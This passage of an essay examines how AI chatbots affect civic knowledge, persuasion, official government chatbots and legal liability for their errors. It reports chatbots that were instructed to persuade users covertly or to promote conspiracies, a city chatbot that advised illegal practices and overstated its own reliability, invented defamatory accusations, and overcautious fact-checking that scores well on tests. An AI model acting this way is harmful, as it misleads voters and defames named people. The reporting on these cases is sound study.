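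where *p* is each member's chance of being right, *ρ* is the correlation between members' errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The paper is about AI agents, but the mathematics applies equally to people. For residents who are right 60% of the time, a correlation of only 0.1 brings the ceiling down from 100% to about 79%. At that level, the town would do better if everyone followed the assistant. The two come out level at a correlation of about 0.04.

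This objection is serious, because the 98% figure describes an ideal town, and in a real one a good assistant could easily improve the majority's judgement. The argument therefore supports only a narrower claim, that the benefit to the group can be much smaller than the benefit to each person, so a study of individuals can't measure the group's benefit.

A newspaper's error can mislead thousands of readers, but rivals and officials can see it and demand a correction. A chatbot answers in private, so a hundred residents could receive the same false figure without anyone at the town hall finding out. Having several newspapers also gives a town some protection because they make different errors, though the Arizona example suggests that using several chatbots may offer less.

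Many public questions have no single right answer. Whether the library is worth its cost, for example, depends on how much people value it. The model applies to the factual part of such questions, such as what the library costs and how many people use it. That part is still important, because residents who agree on priorities can vote for the wrong option if they have the wrong figure.

The model's most important omission is that people can talk before they vote. If all 101 residents have the same false figure, and each has a 5% chance of independently discovering the error, the chance that at least one does is about 99.4%. In a silent vote, that person controls only one vote out of 101, but at a meeting she can show everyone the published budget. Deliberation can let everyone benefit from one person's ability to recognize a false claim, but only if the others listen to her and are willing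 to revise their beliefs.

### What people learn from chatbots

Studies of individuals are fairly reassuring. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,147 people in the UK rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Participants then researched two of these topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a comparison.

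Researching a topic with a chatbot increased people's belief in true statements and reduced their belief in false ones about as much as using search did. The estimated benefit was 0.26 on the researchers' measure, and the estimated difference between the two methods was 0.02. The margin of error for that difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. That range is wider than the one the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest gap in either direction. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

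In a second trial with 1,711 people, some used a version of GPT-4o instructed to support their existing beliefs, and others used a version instructed to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither group ended up with less accurate beliefs than people who used the ordinary version. This is a little surprising, but such instructions may do less harm when people are doing short research tasks with specific facts to find.

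The UK's AI Security Institute, where many of the researchers work, summarizes the results as chatbots leaving people "better informed, not worse." That is true compared with what participants knew beforehand. But the results don't show what would happen to a group, because average scores would be the same whether chatbot users made the same mistakes or different ones. The chatbots also mostly lacked web search, and the statements concerned prominent national issues. Chatbots are more likely to be wrong about obscure topics, such as a town's library budget.

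Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports similar results from two nationally representative American experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people without any help, and about as much as people who used Google.

A chatbot may do better still if it works from a reliable source. Before California's November 2024 election, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some voters BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the official voter guide, and others an ordinary digital guide. BallotBot users answered in-depth questions about the ballot measures more accurately and were less overconfident. Their lower overconfidence is especially encouraging for deliberation, because people who know the limits of their knowledge have more reason to listen to corrections.

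### Persuasive answers and accurate ones

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that some chatbots recommend candidates to voters as well as supplying facts. An AI system that argues for a side can be harder to judge than one that answers a factual question, because the features that make it persuasive can also make it less accurate.

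Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. They rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then used another model to rate the accuracy of the 466,769 factual claims the chatbots made, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

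The most persuasive strategy was to supply a lot of facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when they were told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. But the same instruction made several models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

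With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the chatbot made about 22 factual claims per conversation, of which 29.7% (between six and seven) were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. Persuasion also didn't increase with the number of inaccurate claims once they controlled for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making so many factual claims, perhaps because a model starts to guess once it runs out of well-known facts.

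Inaccurate AI claims can mislead people who judge an argument by how much evidence it contains. A resident who hears 22 facts about library finances might reasonably think the speaker has done some research, but if the facts came from a chatbot, six of them may be wrong. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness isn't inevitable, however. One kind of extra training raised the share of accurate claims by about five percentage points without making the models less persuasive.

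AI can also persuade people to believe things that are false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that models instructed to promote a conspiracy theory raised belief in it about as much as models instructed to debunk it lowered belief. When the models followed their instructions, however, debunking had about three times as much effect as promotion on what people were willing to post online. People may hesitate to say in public what a chatbot has led them to believe in private, which would protect public debate to some extent. They would probably hesitate less to repeat a false but plausible budget figure, because it doesn't carry the social risk of a conspiracy theory.

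### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

In nearly all persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may not choose to have these conversations otherwise. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) examines how much difference this makes.

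Researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary version. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey.

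Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the question had been on a ballot, covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21 points.

One reason is that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. Five weeks in, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the group, so the researchers added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's version. By the end, it had still never mentioned basic income to 40% of the group. Even the people who saw a mention changed their opinions by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark is easier to ignore than a sustained argument, and a covert conversation contained about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212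 in the open one.

The tenfold difference may somewhat exaggerate the contrast. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks before. Among participants in the covert group who had an opening for such a conversation in the final 24 hours, the effect was 0.099, nearly three times the overall covert figure, though this comparison was unplanned and the difference may not be causal. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, around 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Fading could account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

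Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate how much AI persuasion threatens democracy. That seems fair for a company that wants to steer its users secretly, because participants noticed even a restrained attempt to steer them. Compared with the control group, they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

The result is less reassuring about fabrication. A covert persuader has to wait for someone to raise the subject, whereas a fabricated answer responds to a question from a user who wants the information and may be about to use it. However, accidental errors don't all push in the same direction, the way a company's hidden instructions would. The experiment also tested arguments about a policy, which people can weigh against their own values in a way they can't with a date or a sum of money.

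### A false figure at the meeting

There is very little evidence about what happens to a fabricated fact once it enters a real public debate. The experiments measure what one person believes after using a chatbot, but not whether she tells anyone, whether others believe her, or whether somebody corrects the error before it affects a decision.

Zu found that people use AI for practical help with politics much more often than for public argument, so many false answers probably go no further than the person who asked. If a resident does repeat one at a town meeting, a neighbour or the town's finance officer may be there to correct it. But the error could also gain credibility at the meeting, because people hear it from someone they know and may not realize that it came from a chatbot.

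Researchers could study whether AI fabrications enter public debate by looking for errors that have only one plausible source. For example, if a fabricated budget figure that several chatbots repeat turned up in council minutes and letters to the local paper, it would be hard to explain except by people's use of chatbots. An outdated deadline would be a poor choice, since people might have got it from an old leaflet. Until someone does such a study, the evidence doesn't support claims that fabrications are already corrupting public debate or claims that they are harmless.

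### When people dismiss true answers

The opposite failure, rejecting genuine evidence, is old, but AI gives people a new excuse for it. If everyone knows that AI can invent documents and recordings, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage sometimes called the liar's dividend. Coeckelbergh mentions claims that the authorities in Myanmar repeatedly shared fake images and also disputed that evidence of human rights violations was real.

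In his 2022 paper, he argues that fake videos do harm beyond the particular lies they spread. When people can't tell real videos from fake ones, they may stop trusting one another and then lose confidence in their own judgement. They might then let whoever controls the best detection tools decide what is true. In both papers he draws on Hannah Arendt, who thought that totalitarian rule depends less on convinced believers than on people who no longer distinguish fact from fiction.

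That last step is speculative. The 2022 paper notes that citizens might still be confident about spotting misinformation, and that the political effect of deepfakes had so far been limited. Doubting a chatbot is also very different from doubting one's own eyes. A resident's distrust of the chatbot's figure does some good if she reads the town's budget instead, but it does harm if she has no better source or doesn't bother to consult one.

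*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how AI can make people distrust the truth. Across two studies, 705 US adults rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false. They then asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 about each headline and rated the headline again. One version of the chatbot used left-leaning news sources and reflected a left-leaning outlook, and the other leaned right. In the first study, everyone used both versions. In the second, people chose one, and 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning version while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

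| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Average change in trust (five-point scale), first study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People's trust in a headline moved toward the chatbot's verdict, whether that verdict was right or wrong. The chatbots were right between 80% and 91% of the time, so they helped overall. But wrongly calling a true headline false lowered trust in it by about one point, while wrongly calling a false headline true raised trust in it by less than half a point.

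The chatbot's politics mattered surprisingly little. People generally accepted correct verdicts from a chatbot that leaned the other way, though it was less effective at persuading them to trust true headlines that went against their own politics. This suggests that people with opposing views could use different chatbots and still move towards the same answers. The experiment may overstate the effects, though. Participants rated the same headline before and after talking with the chatbot, and some may have changed their rating because they thought the researchers expected it.

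The chatbots also had to consult professional fact-checkers where possible, which an ordinary chatbot may not do. He and colleagues cite an earlier study by DeVerna and colleagues in which ChatGPT labelled only 15% of true headlines as true. A system like that would leave people without confirmation of most true stories, though it might look admirably cautious and would do well in any test that counted only the falsehoods it missed.

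Distrust does most harm to a group when people apply it selectively. Suppose each of the 101 residents dismisses 30% of a chatbot's correct answers. If they do so at random, about 71 of them accept any given answer, and the majority is almost always right. If they instead dismiss the 30% that don't suit their side, a true figure that is unwelcome to 60 residents is rejected by all 60, and the majority gets it wrong, even though a survey would find the same average level of trust in both cases.

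Attacks on AI's reliability could encourage this kind of distrust, much as the accusation of partisan bias made people argue harder against what ChatGPT said about economics. Chatbots do fabricate things, but someone who wants to reject a particular answer can always cite that general fact. Asking for the source is better, because it can lead to either acceptance or rejection, and everyone at the meeting can examine the result.

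### Machine advisers that disagree

Some philosophers think AI could strengthen deliberation if institutions used it carefully. In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) imagines an assembly of several hundred elected representatives who consult language models instead of human experts, then debate and vote. Human experts are scarce, busy and often hard to understand, while a language model is available at any hour, answers follow-up questions in plain language, and can combine knowledge of law, economics and engineering. A member from a poor district could get as much advice as one with a large staff.

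Špecián worries less about fabrication than about the companies behind the models imposing their values on the assembly through what the advice emphasizes or leaves out. He expects debate to expose many false claims, since members have to justify what they say. He thinks the remaining errors are likely to be random and that a majority vote will cancel them out.

The library example shows where this could fail. Špecián says that private consultation makes members more independent, because they don't all sit through the same expert hearing. It does make them less likely to copy one another. But if they all use the same model, they may all copy its errors, and voting can't remove errors that everyone shares. Debate might still catch them if at least one member has learned the truth elsewhere.

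He proposes some safeguards that would help. An assembly could put each question to several models with different training, on the assumption that they will agree on accurate information and diverge when they fabricate. This should work fairly well for random guesses but badly for errors the models share. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* calculates how much error would remain after a majority vote among an unlimited number of AI agents that are each right 80% of the time. With the correlations it measured between open models from different families, 21% to 90% of a single agent's errors would usually remain. A committee of models could therefore be wrong 4% to 18% of the time, compared with 20% for one model.

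Špecián's other suggestion is more promising. Following the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, he would have the models write dissenting opinions as well as a majority view, and explain the weaknesses of each position and the assumptions behind it. Representatives could then see how much the advisers disagreed and about what.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows how much a bare majority verdict can hide. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall. When they split 8 to 6, the chance falls to 84.5%. In general, if each adviser is right with probability *p* and the majority leads by *d* votes, the chance that the majority is right is

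$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}}$$

When a panel of AI advisers votes on an answer, a representative who sees only the verdict will trust a narrow split too much. Publishing the vote gives her evidence of how reliable that particular answer is, but shared errors would make it misleading, because advisers who have all learned the same outdated rule will agree unanimously. A written dissent also gives her reasons she can check. However, a model told to find objections will find some even when the majority is plainly right, so requiring dissent could make settled facts look disputed.

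In *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), Lazar and Manuali argue that language models don't belong in formal democratic decisions but could strengthen the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information and hold their leaders to account. This would keep the final decision in human hands, but residents could still come to a meeting with the same false figures, because they pick up those figures in the informal public sphere.

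AI can also help people talk to each other without telling them what is true. In *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), an assistant suggested rewordings to people discussing a divisive political issue online. They could send the suggestion, edit it or keep their own text. The suggestions improved the quality of the conversations and made people more committed to democratic give and take. Fabrication matters much less in this role, because the people supply the facts and can see what the assistant has changed. Such an assistant might help the residents argue about their library more politely, and perhaps make it easier for someone to admit that her figure was wrong, but someone would still have to check the figure against the budget.

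## Official chatbots, liability and legal duties to disclose

An official name can raise people's trust in a chatbot without making it more reliable. A resident who wants to know the library's real budget will probably look on the town's website. If the site has a chatbot, she may take its answer as the town's, even though a language model wrote it and no official has read it. She trusts the town because she has dealt with its staff and notices for years, but the chatbot has no such record.

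New York City shut down an official chatbot in early 2026. Weeks later, the British government began rolling one out to all users of its app.

### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's website, built GOV.UK Chat to answer questions from the site's guidance. As *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains, a language model first classifies each message as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that the guidance can answer. If the guidance can answer it, the software searches the site for relevant passages, and the model uses them to write a reply with links to the source pages. Separate checks block inappropriate questions and screen the replies.

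GDS invited 1,000 people to try an early version of GOV.UK Chat in 2023. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some of them underestimated or dismissed the risk of error because of the credibility and duty of care they associated with GOV.UK. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes later research in which some users thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly. Others thought they would spot any mistake, or that there couldn't be any because the information came from GOV.UK. A model that rewrites an official page can drop or add a condition, so that last belief would be reasonable only if the chatbot displayed the pages unchanged.

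GDS tried warning users with a short note on the start page and with a separate page before the chat, but neither worked well enough. It then tried messages that appeared one at a time, explained hallucination and asked users to click "I understand" or "tell me more." With these messages, just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could be inaccurate, far more than in earlier tests, although GDS had asked the question slightly differently. The 80% figure may not apply to the app, which has a shorter introduction with one message each on the chatbot's purpose, double-checking its answers and the use of people's data.

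The 2024 messages presented errors as a limitation of all generative AI so that users wouldn't think GOV.UK Chat was unusually bad. That is fair to the product, but users don't learn how often it is wrong.

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), published by GDS, reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it about 26,000 questions. Experts and automated tools rate an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for GOV.UK's published content, and many of the "inaccurate" answers deal correctly with part of the question. This strict test doesn't show how many answers would seriously mislead someone.

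The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate or incomplete one and 12 get none.

User satisfaction is a poor substitute for these figures. After the 2023 pilot, nearly 70% of those surveyed found the chatbot useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the later survey of app users, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied. Both surveys were small (157 responses and apparently only 45), but there is no clear sign in them that users were more satisfied when the chatbot was more accurate.

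GDS made GOV.UK Chat available in its app on 26 March 2026 but did not announce the launch until 14 May. By then, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The government's download page for the app still listed the chatbot in August. GDS planned to start testing ways to add it to the website later in 2026.

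### MyCity

New York launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners follow the city's rules. At a panel in March 2024, the commissioner for small businesses, Kevin Kim, said it had already "garnered trust." Later that month, the news outlets The Markup and THE CITY reported that the chatbot was telling people to break the law. According to *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), it said employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Taking tips and refusing cash are both illegal, and landlords may refuse vouchers only in rare circumstances.

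The chatbot's page already carried a warning that it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content." Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city kept the chatbot online and strengthened the warning. The city now described it as a beta product and told users to double-check its information and not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

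The new warning contradicted the chatbot's answers and undermined its purpose. New York had built the chatbot to tell business owners what the law required of them, so an owner who took the warning seriously would have had little reason to use it.

In December 2025, the city's financial watchdog published its *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The technology office claimed that more than 95% of the chatbot's responses were accurate. The auditors found that the office had calculated this figure by dividing by the number of prompts it had recorded. When they divided by the number of questions people had asked, accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office had also left out answers it considered to have "room for improvement."

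The two sides also disagreed about user feedback, though neither side's figure measures accuracy. Over two months, people asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The office put negative feedback at about 2% of all responses, which counts everyone who didn't rate an answer as satisfied. The auditors put it at 71% of ratings, which reflects only the 3% of answers that people rated.

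Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

The auditors' figures for MyCity are close to GOV.UK Chat's 90%, yet New York closed its chatbot and the UK expanded its own. The two chatbots probably differed more in accuracy than these figures show, because GDS counts many incomplete answers as inaccurate, while New York left out answers that needed improvement. In both cases the organization that ran the chatbot produced the underlying scores, so an outsider can't easily tell how large the difference is.

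### Chatbot errors in court

At the panel in New York, Kim had mentioned a mistake by an Air Canada chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government." The customer, Jake Moffatt, needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Its answer linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused the refund.

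Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal. To win such a claim, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found that Moffatt had shown all of this and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

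The ruling doesn't settle whether a warning that the chatbot might be wrong would have changed the outcome. It mentions no such warning, and Air Canada didn't explain what kind of software the chatbot was. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal didn't need to decide whether such terms could protect a company. The tribunal based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between a business and its customer, which may not exist when a city gives residents free information.

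OpenAI's warnings did count in its favour in a defamation case the following year. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun rights group, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money. Walters sued in Georgia, where he had to show that a reader could reasonably take the statement as fact (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI*, 2025).

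The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact without trying to verify it. He knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, he had seen repeated warnings, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's data. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The court also cited the warnings and OpenAI's efforts to reduce fabrication as evidence that the company hadn't acted with "actual malice," the fault a public figure must prove. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent either, and he admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

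Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the claim was so weak that it offers limited guidance for other cases. He also points out that if warnings alone are enough to defeat such claims, bringing more of them is pointless. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, expects the court's assumption about readers to become harder to defend as people trust AI more. She suggests a similar claim might fail in England for the simpler reason that English law requires serious harm to reputation, which is hard to prove if the only reader didn't believe the accusation.

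A Munich court took a stricter view of Google's AI Overviews in 2026. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the summaries described an alleged fraud scheme, and that a similar summary appeared even after the companies involved sent Google a formal legal warning. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reported for the broadcaster DW that the court rejected this argument because the overview made a complete statement of its own and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. The court ordered Google to stop repeating the false claims, and Google said it would appeal.

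The facts help explain the different results. Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot, had seen its warnings and didn't believe the answer, while someone who types a company's name into a search engine may not be thinking about AI. The Munich reasoning leaves open whether a prominent warning on the summary itself would have changed the outcome.

Robert Starbuck's case against Google can also go ahead, though he may still lose. Delaware's Superior Court refused to dismiss it in July (*Starbuck v. Google*, 2026). Starbuck alleges, among other things, that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and he says he learned this from the chatbot itself (Claims Journal, 2026). The judge thought it was too early to rule out deliberate bias. Starbuck will need better evidence at trial, since a chatbot's account of its own design may be another fabrication.

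### Who bears the cost of an error

General warnings do little to change how people use AI answers. If courts still give these warnings a lot of weight, a company can shift responsibility to its users without making them much safer.

Defamation makes the problem worse, because the person harmed isn't the one who saw the warning. Suppose a chatbot tells 100 voters that a council candidate stole from a charity, and 70 of them believe it despite the warning under the text box. The candidate may lose the election, but she has no claim against the company if a court decides that a reasonable reader who had seen the warning would have doubted the answer.

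Courts would also be wrong to ignore warnings altogether. The Georgia court reasoned that if a company were negligent merely because it knew its model made errors, nobody could run a language model without being liable for every error, however much care they took. Warnings can be part of that care. A court could give a warning more weight if the company had evidence that it worked, such as tests showing that users noticed it and then checked the chatbot's answers. GDS's research on whether people understood its messages is a start, but people may understand a warning without acting on it.

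Courts' expectations also depend on who is using the answer. Blanchard and colleagues point out that judges in several countries have penalized lawyers for submitting AI-fabricated citations. They cite a public database that listed 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings by May 2026. Lawyers have a professional duty to check their sources and the training to do it. A tenant asking an official chatbot about an appeal deadline is in much the same position as Moffatt, who had no reason to think one part of a website was less accurate than another.

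Lawsuits are an awkward remedy for many civic errors, however. Moffatt lost the difference between two fares, and the tenant could add up the weeks of benefit she missed, but a lost vote is hard to value in money. A voter who misses a registration deadline would therefore struggle to win meaningful damages, even if she could prove that the chatbot's operator had been careless.

### What the law makes companies disclose

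Lawmakers can also require disclosure in advance. Article 50 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is already obvious. It also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and, in some cases, a visible label. Text published to inform the public on matters of public interest needs such a label unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Under the act as adopted, Article 50 would begin to apply on 2 August 2026.

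A chatbot can meet the duty to identify itself as AI even if half its answers are wrong. The duty helps people who might mistake the chatbot for a council employee, but most people who open ChatGPT already know it is AI, so telling them again is unlikely to do much. In the experiment on sycophancy, a banner that only labelled the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect.

Article 15 of the act comes closer to requiring error rates, since it makes providers of "high-risk" AI systems state each system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A system that a public authority uses to judge who is eligible for a benefit counts as high-risk, but one that only explains the rules to applicants probably doesn't. The instructions are also meant for the organization that uses the system, so a citizen might never see the figure.

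European data protection law requires accuracy only for information about identifiable people. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organizations must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. People can also demand that organizations correct false data about them. In 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities concluded that warning users about ChatGPT's possible errors wasn't enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. On that view, a warning wouldn't excuse an invented expenses scandal about a named candidate. The GDPR doesn't cover a false registration deadline, because it isn't personal data.

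American consumer protection law can restrict what companies say about an AI system's abilities. Blanchard and colleagues describe a $193,000 penalty that the Federal Trade Commission imposed on DoNotPay for claiming without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. Such rules can stop a company from exaggerating how reliable its chatbot is, but this doesn't help when the company makes no claim about accuracy.

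### Alternatives to warnings

A public body could publish its chatbot's error rate for each kind of question. GDS gives one figure for all topics, so users can't tell whether answers about benefits are less accurate than answers about driving licences. Measuring each topic separately would mainly require expert time. To estimate an error rate of about 10% to within three percentage points with 95% confidence, assessors would need to mark about 384 answers on each topic. GDS reviewed 1,338 questions in its app study, enough for only three topics at that precision. It would also have to repeat the work whenever the model or the law changed much. As New York's 95% figure showed, the public also needs to know what the organization counted.

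Links to the responsible authority take less effort to provide. Each GOV.UK Chat answer includes links, labelled "check this answer," to the pages the model used. But following them takes users time, and if the model chose the wrong page, users may not find the error there. The chatbot in *Moffatt* also linked to the right policy, and both the Canadian tribunal and the Munich court held that a link didn't excuse the wrong answer beside it.

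A chatbot can also refuse to answer questions it is likely to get wrong. GOV.UK Chat doesn't try to give advice, and when the guidance covers only part of a question, it gives a partial answer. GDS found that the chatbot sometimes failed to answer people because of how they had phrased their questions, so GDS changed it to ask for clarification.

A chatbot's refusals can affect some users more than others. When auditors asked MyCity about "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old," they got no useful answer, but a tidier version of the question got a detailed one. Even typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response. The New York City Comptroller warned that this could particularly affect people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language, who may also find it hardest to search the official website instead. Organizations should publish the share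 of questions a chatbot answers alongside its accuracy, because refusing more questions can raise its accuracy score.

Independent audits can test all of these claims. In Britain, the fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun publishing reports from its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark, starting with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Auditors need money, expertise and, for an official chatbot, access to its records. New York's auditors had that access and used it to recalculate the chatbot's accuracy rate, but they published their report more than two years after its launch, and the technology office rejected all seven of their recommendations. According to The Markup, someone on the new mayor's transition team had read the news reports and brought the chatbot to his attention, suggesting that cutting it would save money.
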